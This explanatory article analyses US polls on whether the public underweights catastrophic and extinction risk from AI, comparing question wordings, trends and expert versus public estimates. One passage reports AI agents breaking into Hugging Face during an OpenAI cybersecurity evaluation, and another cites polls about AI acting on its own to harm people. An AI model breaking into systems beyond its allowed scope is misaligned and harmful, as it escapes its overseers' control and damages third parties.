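# Does the Public Underweight Catastrophic AI Risk? What the Polls Show

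## What would it mean for the public to underweight a catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Extinction risk covers only the outcomes in which no humans survive. Everyday AI harms, by contrast, are those people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss, scams, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), misinformation and loss of privacy. Pollsters have asked Americans about all of these, and the answers on catastrophe look hard to reconcile. Large majorities agree that AI could threaten humanity and want its development to slow down, yet about 1% name technology when asked for the country's most important problem.

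On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement below). In it, the signatories call for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did much to bring extinction risk into public debate, and pollsters have since reused its wording. David Krueger, a researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

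The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune (2023) that a longer text can bury its core message and that people object to small details. Fortune was more critical, arguing that a sentence without policies let company heads advertise the power of their technology without committing to anything. The brevity also makes the statement less useful for studying public opinion. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at one in two can both agree with it, and their agreement doesn't show what either would give up to reduce the risk.

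### Four things a poll can measure

Belief is how likely a person thinks the danger is. A pollster can ask for a percentage or ask a question like "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?"

Worry is how much a danger troubles a person, and it need not match the odds. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked US adult citizens how concerned they were about AI ending the human race; 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. An earlier, similar question had assumed that AI could end humanity. YouGov removed that assumption, and the result hardly changed. Other wording changes matter more when comparing polls. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That question did not name AI, so the lower total does not show that fear of AI declined.

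Policy preference is what a person thinks governments or companies should do. To measure it, some pollsters have asked whether respondents agree with the CAIS statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists a July 2023 national poll in which a large majority agreed and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which fewer than half did. This is an endorsement question, which asks whether the respondent agrees with a statement or supports a policy. Such questions are easy to answer and to compare across groups. But some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts in front of them (acquiescence), and respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

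Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects people's political choices. Pollsters usually measure it with a question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s, which respondents answer without a list of options: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

A voter might think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, be very concerned about it, and want the government to slow development down, yet name housing costs when asked for the most important problem. Her answers are consistent, because the question allowed only one answer and paying rent is a more immediate problem for her.

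*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) gives a formal model that separates an issue's importance from how much of a problem it is. Each voter gives every issue a weight, its importance (I), and the weights sum to 1. Each issue is also a problem to some degree (P), which grows with the distance between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting. Multiplying the two gives how important a problem the issue is, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest I × P.

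In an invented example, our voter gives housing a weight of 0.5, health care 0.3 and AI 0.2, and scores them as problems at 8, 5 and 9 out of 10. Multiplying each weight by its score gives 4.0 for housing, 1.5 for health care and 1.8 for AI, so she answers "housing" even though she rates AI the worst problem. She would give the same answer if she gave AI no weight at all. If housing costs eased until she scored that problem at only 3, its product would drop to 1.5 and she would answer "AI", though her opinion of AI had not changed. Real poll answers also depend on conditions in this way. Wlezien's analysis of Gallup data from 1973 to 2000 found that mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened.

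So a low score on the most-important-problem question is weak evidence of indifference. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" probably wouldn't help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* and found strikingly similar answers. They concluded that an effective measure of issue importance "remains elusive".

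The words "country" and "today" also make people less likely to name any danger that is global and lies in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested this with climate change. In September 2009 they randomly assigned about 900 American adults to one of four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. Asking about the world instead of the country raised that to 7%, and asking about the world's future raised it to 14%. The last version asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nobody acted to stop it. It raised the figure to 25%, ahead of every other answer, while mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% to 10%. Yeager and colleagues included the condition that nobody acts because they suspected that some people leave a grave problem unnamed when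 they expect society to deal with it.

The traditional question therefore measures something narrower than how much people care. It is still useful, because politicians face voters who live in this country today, and a concern that people raise only when a pollster asks about the world's future may not change many votes.

Many voters show this pattern of high belief and low salience. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The headline's "don't care" overstates this result, since those voters could still have ranked AI third.

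If a pollster draws a few hundred or a few thousand respondents at random, the result will usually be close to what a census would have found, and the margin of error describes how close. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* uses the example of a simple random sample of 1,067 people, which has a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points. If the survey were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3 points of the truth. For a subgroup of 160 people in the same sample, the margin is 8 points. Real samples contain too many of the people who are easy to reach, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those from underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population. Weighting reduces bias but widens the margin. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a typical case, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels for the AI Policy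 Institute and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. Its stated margin is 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The margin covers only the error from random sampling. It leaves out the effects of misleading wording, careless answers and the absence of people who never join web panels, which are probably larger problems for questions about human extinction.

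### Underweight compared with what?

People underweight a risk when they give it less weight than it deserves, so judging whether the public does this requires a standard for how much weight the risk deserves. There are at least three possible standards, and a person can meet one without meeting the others.

Expert opinion is the obvious benchmark for public estimates of AI risk, but it is an uncertain one. By that standard, the public underweights the risk if it puts the chance of catastrophe much lower than people who study AI do. But experts' estimates vary widely, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Experts also disagree about which dangers from AI matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks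 ranked first at 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and several others just above 21%. The experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may come from the study's design, since the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the whole list. Still, if specialists' concerns can differ from their severity ratings, it would be odd to treat a similar gap among the public as proof of error.

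A more basic limit is that expert probabilities can correct a belief about the risk, but they do not determine how high AI should rank against concerns such as wages, wars and hospitals.

An expected-loss calculation is meant to supply that ranking. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, which puts rare disasters and daily ones on one scale. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Among 340 million Americans, that is 3.4 million expected deaths, or an average of 68,000 a year. A 0.01% chance gives an average of 680 a year.

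Road crashes make a useful comparison because the deaths are well measured and the public knows the danger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025. The toll kept falling in the first half of 2026, when about 16,750 people died, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). At the 2025 rate, a 1% extinction risk over the 50 years is nearly twice as bad as the roads in expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk is less than a fiftieth as bad. The two are equal at a probability of about 0.54%.

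That result should make anyone cautious about the word "underweight". A respondent who says "very unlikely" could mean 1% or 0.01%, and AI deserves more attention than all the country's car crashes at 1% but only a small fraction as much at 0.01%. The calculation also depends on its other inputs. If the same 1% risk applies to a 20-year period, the annual average rises to 170,000 deaths. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States, everyone not yet born, and catastrophes that people survive. No actual year would have the average of 68,000 deaths, because the calculation assumes a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

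Economists have done versions of this calculation in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Avoiding a 0.01% risk would be worth only $1,000 per person in total, so the amount worth spending still depends on the disputed probability.

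Such arguments don't depend on caring intensely about the far future, though many people suspect they do. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no value. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

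Priority should depend on how much of a loss somebody can prevent, not just on its size, and here road safety has an advantage over AI policy. Estimated road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025. Road-safety officials can also point to measures with known effects, such as giving blood transfusions before a crash victim reaches hospital, which NHTSA credits with cutting deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37%. To match a gain of 2,600 lives a year, an AI policy would have to reduce a 1% extinction risk to about 0.96%, a modest cut that nobody has a way to detect. If the risk were only 0.01%, eliminating it would save 680 expected lives a year, about a quarter as many.

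This objection is a good one, and Jones grants its central point, that the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending would be. But the objection does not automatically favor the roads. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), from an organization that advises people on careers, counts neglect as one of the things that make a problem pressing. The reasoning is that when few people have worked on a danger, cheap and effective measures may remain untried. Whether that holds for AI is an open question about remedies, and a voter can be right about the size of the danger but wrong about the remedies, or vice versa.

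The remaining standard is whether people's priorities are consistent with their own stated beliefs. Someone who says that AI will probably end humanity but gives the matter no weight in any political choice seems to be underweighting the risk, given what they believe. A pollster can apply this standard without knowing the true probability, but it depends heavily on the stated belief being real. Some answers are nonattitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no view until they were asked, and it makes little sense to hold anyone to those. Even a sincere believer may have a consistent reason for ranking AI low. They may think that nothing would help, that others are handling the problem, or that the danger is a century away.

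### Two explanations of the gap

The belief explanation is that catastrophic AI risk gets little political attention because people think it unlikely or far off. If that is right, most people's probability estimates should be low, or their timelines long. People who think a catastrophe is likely and near should rank AI much higher as an issue than everyone else does. A warning that changes someone's estimate should also change their priorities.

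The priority explanation is that people accept the danger but do not let it guide their votes or demands. If so, the public could rate the risk as high as experts do, or higher, and still rank AI low among political issues. People who expect catastrophe would vote on much the same issues as people who do not, and a persuasive warning would increase belief or worry without changing how people rank the issues.

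The two explanations can both be partly true, and research gives each some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation, report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, but that AI ranks below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. This seems to fit the priority explanation. They also report that the public, like experts, considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely, which fits the belief explanation. People can coherently worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, so this evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations.

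According to figures from The Argument, 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 25% think so but don't list AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who do both, or roughly 7% of those who think extinction likely. In all, 6% of voters listed AI, so the other 4% came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, or between 5% and 6% of that group. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but the difference between the two groups is tiny. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter called AI a top issue, and most of those who called it one apparently had other reasons.

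This appears to favor the priority explanation, but there are two serious arguments for the belief explanation. Respondents who chose "likely" may have been reporting a passing impression rather than a settled belief. The published summary also gives no date for the extinction, so some of that 27% may have been thinking of one that would happen after they and their grandchildren had died.

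## How many people think AI could cause a catastrophe?

Between 4% and 73% of Americans identify AI as a threat to human survival, depending on how pollsters ask. Judging by the few questions that pollsters have repeated, this range comes mostly from differences between the questions and much less from people changing their minds.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Among American adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people and that 2% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac usually polls by phone, while most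 of the polling evidence on AI comes from web panels. In its May 2026 survey, live interviewers called random landline and cell phone numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). That survey reached 1,316 adults and had a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the margin for 1,202 people should be slightly wider.

Two weeks earlier, from September 13 to 15, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The 37% in the top two categories are more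 informative than the 63%, because respondents could interpret "moderate" in very different ways. Even the 17% is hard to interpret. That is a lot of people to be almost certain that humanity will end, and some of them may have meant only that a risk almost certainly exists.

Politico's stated margin of 2.2 points is what a simple random sample of 2,064 adults would have, so it seems not to account for weighting. CBS News (2026) surveyed the same number of adults for a May poll on AI with YouGov and gave a margin of 2.7 points. The half-point difference hardly matters when the total is 63%, but it does matter to anyone looking for small changes between polls.

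CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people can be much less serious than causing extinction, and could include an AI agent emptying somebody's bank account. The result shows that most people take seriously the idea of an AI system doing damage that nobody told it to do, which many accounts of a catastrophe depend on, but it doesn't show how severe they think the damage could be.

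### Why Quinnipiac got 73% and YouGov 41%

The 41% comes from the question about "a technology" ending the human race, which YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens from February 18 to March 1, 2026. About 45% were not concerned. A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens a similar question that named AI, and 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat).

The order of those two totals is odd. Everyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so the broader question should get the higher number. Four points is within sampling error, but YouGov found a much larger gap of this kind in April 2023, when 43% were concerned about the human race ending and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general category that contains it. Naming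 a cause gives people something to picture, so Quinnipiac's total is higher than the 41% partly because its question mentioned AI.

The verbs probably matter more. YouGov asks about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten", has two hedges, and humanity can survive a threat. Someone who thinks AI might one day start a terrible war that many people would survive has good reason to tell Quinnipiac they are concerned, but not YouGov.

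YouGov also makes it easier to avoid the question. In its spring 2026 poll, 18% chose "not sure", while 2% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's. Telephone interviewers usually record "don't know" only when someone volunteers it, but a web survey can list it as an answer. If we leave the undecided out of both polls, the YouGov figure rises from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which cuts the difference from 28 points to about 20. This assumes that undecided people, if pressed, would split the same way as everyone else, and nobody knows whether they would.

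Both pollsters also use the word "concerned", which is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization that ran its own poll soon after YouGov's, pointed out that a respondent could take it to mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Extinction would be extremely bad, so on the second reading even a person who thinks it very unlikely should be "very concerned". Rethink Priorities tried to isolate anxiety by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, but the question covered every kind of harm, not just extinction.

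Timing could also explain some of the gap. Both YouGov polls came before a summer and fall of alarming news about AI, and Quinnipiac's came after. Because the pollsters also worded their questions differently, separating the effect of the news from the effect of the wording would require asking the same question repeatedly.

### The YouGov question since 2023

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is the closest thing to a long-running measure, but it drew criticism when first asked. In early April 2023, YouGov put three questions to 20,810 adults. The first was about the chance of AI overtaking human intelligence. The second was about a six-month pause in some AI development, and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third asked how concerned people were about AI ending the human race. Critics on social media and in the press objected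 that this order pushed people toward alarm and that the survey assumed AI could end humanity.

YouGov redesigned the survey within days and ran it again on April 7–11 with 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the pause question later and dropped the one about AI's intelligence. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. It then asked how likely AI was to end the human race, and people who answered "impossible" were not asked how concerned they were. YouGov also put AI on a list with eight other possible causes of extinction.

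One in ten people answered "impossible", and 46% said they were concerned, the same as in the original survey. This is only weak evidence that the original survey didn't overstate concern. People who think extinction by AI is impossible would mostly have answered "not at all concerned" in the original survey, so giving them a separate answer could hardly lower the number who were concerned. YouGov also changed several things at once, and the effects may have cancelled out. Removing the open letter may have reduced concern, while the new opening questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

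The list of rival causes was the more useful change. AI ranked fifth of the nine for concern:

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

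A quarter of Americans expressed concern about aliens wiping out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed in the poll. That suggests a fair amount of the concern about AI comes from a general willingness to express concern about any cause a poll lists. This can't explain all of it, because the share concerned about AI was 21 points higher than the share concerned about aliens.

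The worry is also common among people familiar with AI. In the same poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of this difference. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 (60% against 30%), and CBS News has found that younger people use AI more.

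YouGov has asked the question several times since. The November 2023 result comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported the late 2024 result. The 2025 figure is from YouGov (2025), and the last row shows the spring 2026 poll discussed above.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race |
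|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points and then came back. Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce with samples of this size. A reading of 37% in March 2025 also makes it unlikely that the low point was a single bad sample. Concern may have fallen because much of it in 2023 was a response to headlines, which then faded. The first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause, and the CAIS statement followed in May. This explanation is a guess, and the series has too few points to test it.

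The recovery coincided with more negative views of AI in general. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in the spring of 2026. People who come to dislike AI because of deepfakes or lost jobs may also become more willing to express concern about extinction, without having thought any more about it.

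The series shows no lasting increase in worry, at least up to April 2026. AI systems improved enormously over those three years, but people were about as worried at the end as at the start.

### Did the events of 2026 change anyone's mind?

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Days earlier, as Landymore recounts, a researcher had quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". If news can change what the public believes about catastrophic AI risk, these events should have changed it.

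Pew Research Center (2026) provides a decent baseline for general attitudes. It surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, just before the break-in, and 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. The later survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so this is not a clear change, and a sharp rise in the fall would not simply have continued an existing trend.

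Quinnipiac has the cleanest comparison of opinion before and after the events, because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed" from March. But the question is about daily life, and someone who read about the break-in could become more worried about humanity's survival while still expecting AI to be useful at work.

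YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, has the best evidence on public concern about extinction. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

It is less clear when this changed. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national total, provided other people's views didn't change. Yet the national total was no higher in April 2026 than in 2023. Some of the liberal increase may therefore have come after April, though a 5-point difference is close to the limit of what polls of this size can detect. There is also evidence that the divide had begun to open before the summer. In YouGov's February–March survey about "a technology", 46% of Democrats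 and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

Other September polls also found a political divide, but they don't establish its cause. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll for The Economist in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

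A break-in by AI agents is evidence about AI that should carry the same weight for conservatives as for liberals. Yet conservatives ended up where they had been in 2023, which suggests that many people were following politicians they trust. President Trump had been dismissing warnings about extinction. Distrust of the people giving the warnings may also have played a part. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

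At most, these polls show a rise in worry among liberals, some of it probably recent. They can't separate the effect of the break-in from that of the September appeals, which came only two months later. The gap between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% is also poor evidence of a jump, because so much of it comes from the wording of the questions.

### Possible, likely and most likely

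Worry is only indirect evidence of what people believe, but polls that ask directly how likely extinction is get equally scattered answers. In YouGov's redesigned 2023 poll, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. In The Argument's June 2026 poll of registered voters, the figure was 27%. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that most of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo on October 23–27, 2025, thought AI would one day destroy humanity.

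These results are not good evidence that belief rose in 2025 and collapsed by the following summer. In the October poll, 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. Those two views contradict each other, yet the percentages add up to 115%. Some people may have changed their minds over the winter. More likely, many people will call almost any statement about the future of AI "somewhat likely", which is a form of the acquiescence that affects endorsement questions.

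The numbers are much lower when the question sets a deadline. YouGov's question set no time limit, so its 44% could include people thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and adjusted the answers to match the national population. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10. The deadline may not explain the whole drop, because "moderately likely" is a slightly different standard from YouGov's "somewhat likely". But the lower numbers support the belief explanation in one respect, since they suggest that many people who accept that AI could end humanity do not expect it to happen soon.

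In the same Rethink Priorities survey, people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. About 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change came second. AI came last of the five named threats, behind pandemics (8%) and an asteroid strike.

The 4% and 73% figures can both be right because they come from different kinds of question. Respondents can answer yes to "Could AI threaten human survival?" if they think the danger clears some minimum level, and they can say the same of as many other dangers as they like. When asked which cause is most likely, they can choose only one. If every citizen of a country put the chance of extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war and 5% from AI, all of them could tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI, but none would choose it as the most likely cause. AI would still get 0% if they all raised their estimate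 for it to 9%. Asking for the most likely cause can also overstate concern, since a person who thinks human extinction is practically impossible may pick AI as the least far-fetched option and count toward the 4%.

The answers also depend on which other causes people can choose. In the Rethink Priorities survey, Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose AI, 6% against 3%. They were much less likely to choose climate change, which left more of their votes for other causes. YouGov (2025) found the same pattern in August 2025, when it let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did (18% against 12%) and climate change far less often (12% against 56%). Many Democrats considered another danger more pressing, so these results don't show that they were less worried about AI. When concern about AI had grown a year later, the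 increase was among liberals.

Overall, 16% of people in the August 2025 poll named AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). Some of the increase from 4% is automatic, because having three choices gives people more chances to name each cause. But nuclear war rose only from 42% to 55%, while AI's share quadrupled. Either AI is a common second or third choice, or more people had come to see it as a serious possibility since 2023. The two polls' methods differ too much to tell which.

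## Is the public's estimate of the danger lower than the experts'?

Americans who give a percentage for the risk of extinction from AI typically put it about as high as AI researchers do, and in one large poll they put it three times as high. The public's estimate is lower than the experts' for smaller AI disasters, which experts think are far more likely than extinction. But these percentages, especially the public's, can change greatly with how the question is asked. In one study, changing the answer format cut the typical estimate by a factor of 600,000.

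Rethink Priorities first asked people to rate the danger in words instead of numbers. In its April 2023 poll, 9% of Americans said extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years. When asked how many others would say so, respondents guessed 18% on average. People who are embarrassed to admit their own fear may still say that others are afraid, so the 9% may be slightly too low. Alternatively, respondents may have overestimated how worried others are.

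In early June, days after the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From the answers of 2,407 adults, it estimated a national mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people would have said exactly zero.

The two polls are hard to reconcile. In April, nearly four in five Americans did not think extinction was even moderately likely within 50 years. In June, half of Americans put the chance at 15% or more by 2100. The longer period explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from people who would call the risk "slightly likely" but give a fairly high number when asked for a probability.

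No national pollster appears to have repeated the percentage question in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether this year's alarming news changed the answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a small, informal poll of Americans on arguments for AI risk, and the pollsters found the results "very confusing".

### The experts' 5%

The best-known expert figure also dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version limited to the next 100 years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%.

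A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 16%. The 62% answer accounts for more than three-quarters of that mean, and no low answer can offset it because nobody can answer below zero.

The median shows what a typical respondent believes. The mean is closer to the right input for an expected-loss calculation, if we treat every respondent as equally likely to be right. Reporting the mean instead of the median makes the danger look greater, and headline writers can choose whichever suits them, so a comparison of two groups has to use the same measure for both.

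The public gave higher estimates than the researchers by both median (15% versus 5%) and mean (26% versus about 16%). The difference in wording should have made the public's estimates lower, because Americans were asked only about extinction by 2100, while the researchers' question also counted disempowerment and had no deadline.

The public's estimate may be higher than the experts' partly because some respondents had no estimate to give. Survey researchers have long known that some people answer "50%" to mean "I don't know", since the middle of the scale feels safe to someone with no view. If a fifth of Americans answered 50% for this reason and the rest averaged 20%, the mean would be 26%. These answers would also raise the median. Without them, the median would be the answer that had been at the 40th percentile, somewhere below 15%. Pollsters can check for this by asking everyone who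 answers 50% whether they mean even odds or are just unsure.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey object to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) add in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

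These are fair reasons to distrust the 5% as a measure of the danger, but they matter less for the comparison with the public. Rethink Priorities' question raised the idea of extinction in much the same way, so if that inflates answers, it probably inflated both groups' answers. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because about one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and people who worry about catastrophe have more reason than others to fill in a long survey about it.

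### Asking both groups the same question

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, estimated risks to humanity. The organizers also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions, as a stand-in for the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a newer comparison, as part of a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, all three groups estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

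| Event | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (2022) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause by 2100 (2022) | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The college graduates' estimate of extinction risk, 2%, was a little below the experts' and about five times the superforecasters'. It was also far below the 15% that Rethink Priorities found a year later. The graduates were more educated than the Rethink Priorities respondents and answered before ChatGPT made AI a common topic, but neither fact is likely to explain a sevenfold difference.

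The 2026 result is the best evidence so far for the belief explanation. For a kind of AI disaster that could plausibly happen within a few years, the public's estimate of the risk is about half the experts', possibly because the public expects AI to improve more slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

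The public's date already looks much too late. On May 8, 2026, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. Experts have a better record on such questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress but were clearly more accurate than the educated public.

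The public expects less from AI than experts do, but is also less optimistic about its effects. In the survey on timelines, 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Someone can dislike AI because of what it is doing now and still underestimate what it will be able to do in 2035.

The size of a disaster also seems to affect experts' answers far more than the public's. Experts gave a 62% chance to the event with 50 deaths. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, their median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, so they considered the smaller event at least 12 times as likely. (By 2100, those medians rise to 2% and 10%.) The public gave 35% to the smaller event, and in Rethink Priorities' poll its median for the death of everyone was 15%. Taken together,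 the public's answers would imply that more than two-fifths of the disasters that kill 50 people go on to kill everyone. The polls are three years apart and have different deadlines, so this calculation isn't a reliable measure of what the public believes. But the similarity of the public's answers is what we would expect if many people choose a percentage that feels suitably worrying without thinking much about the size of the event.

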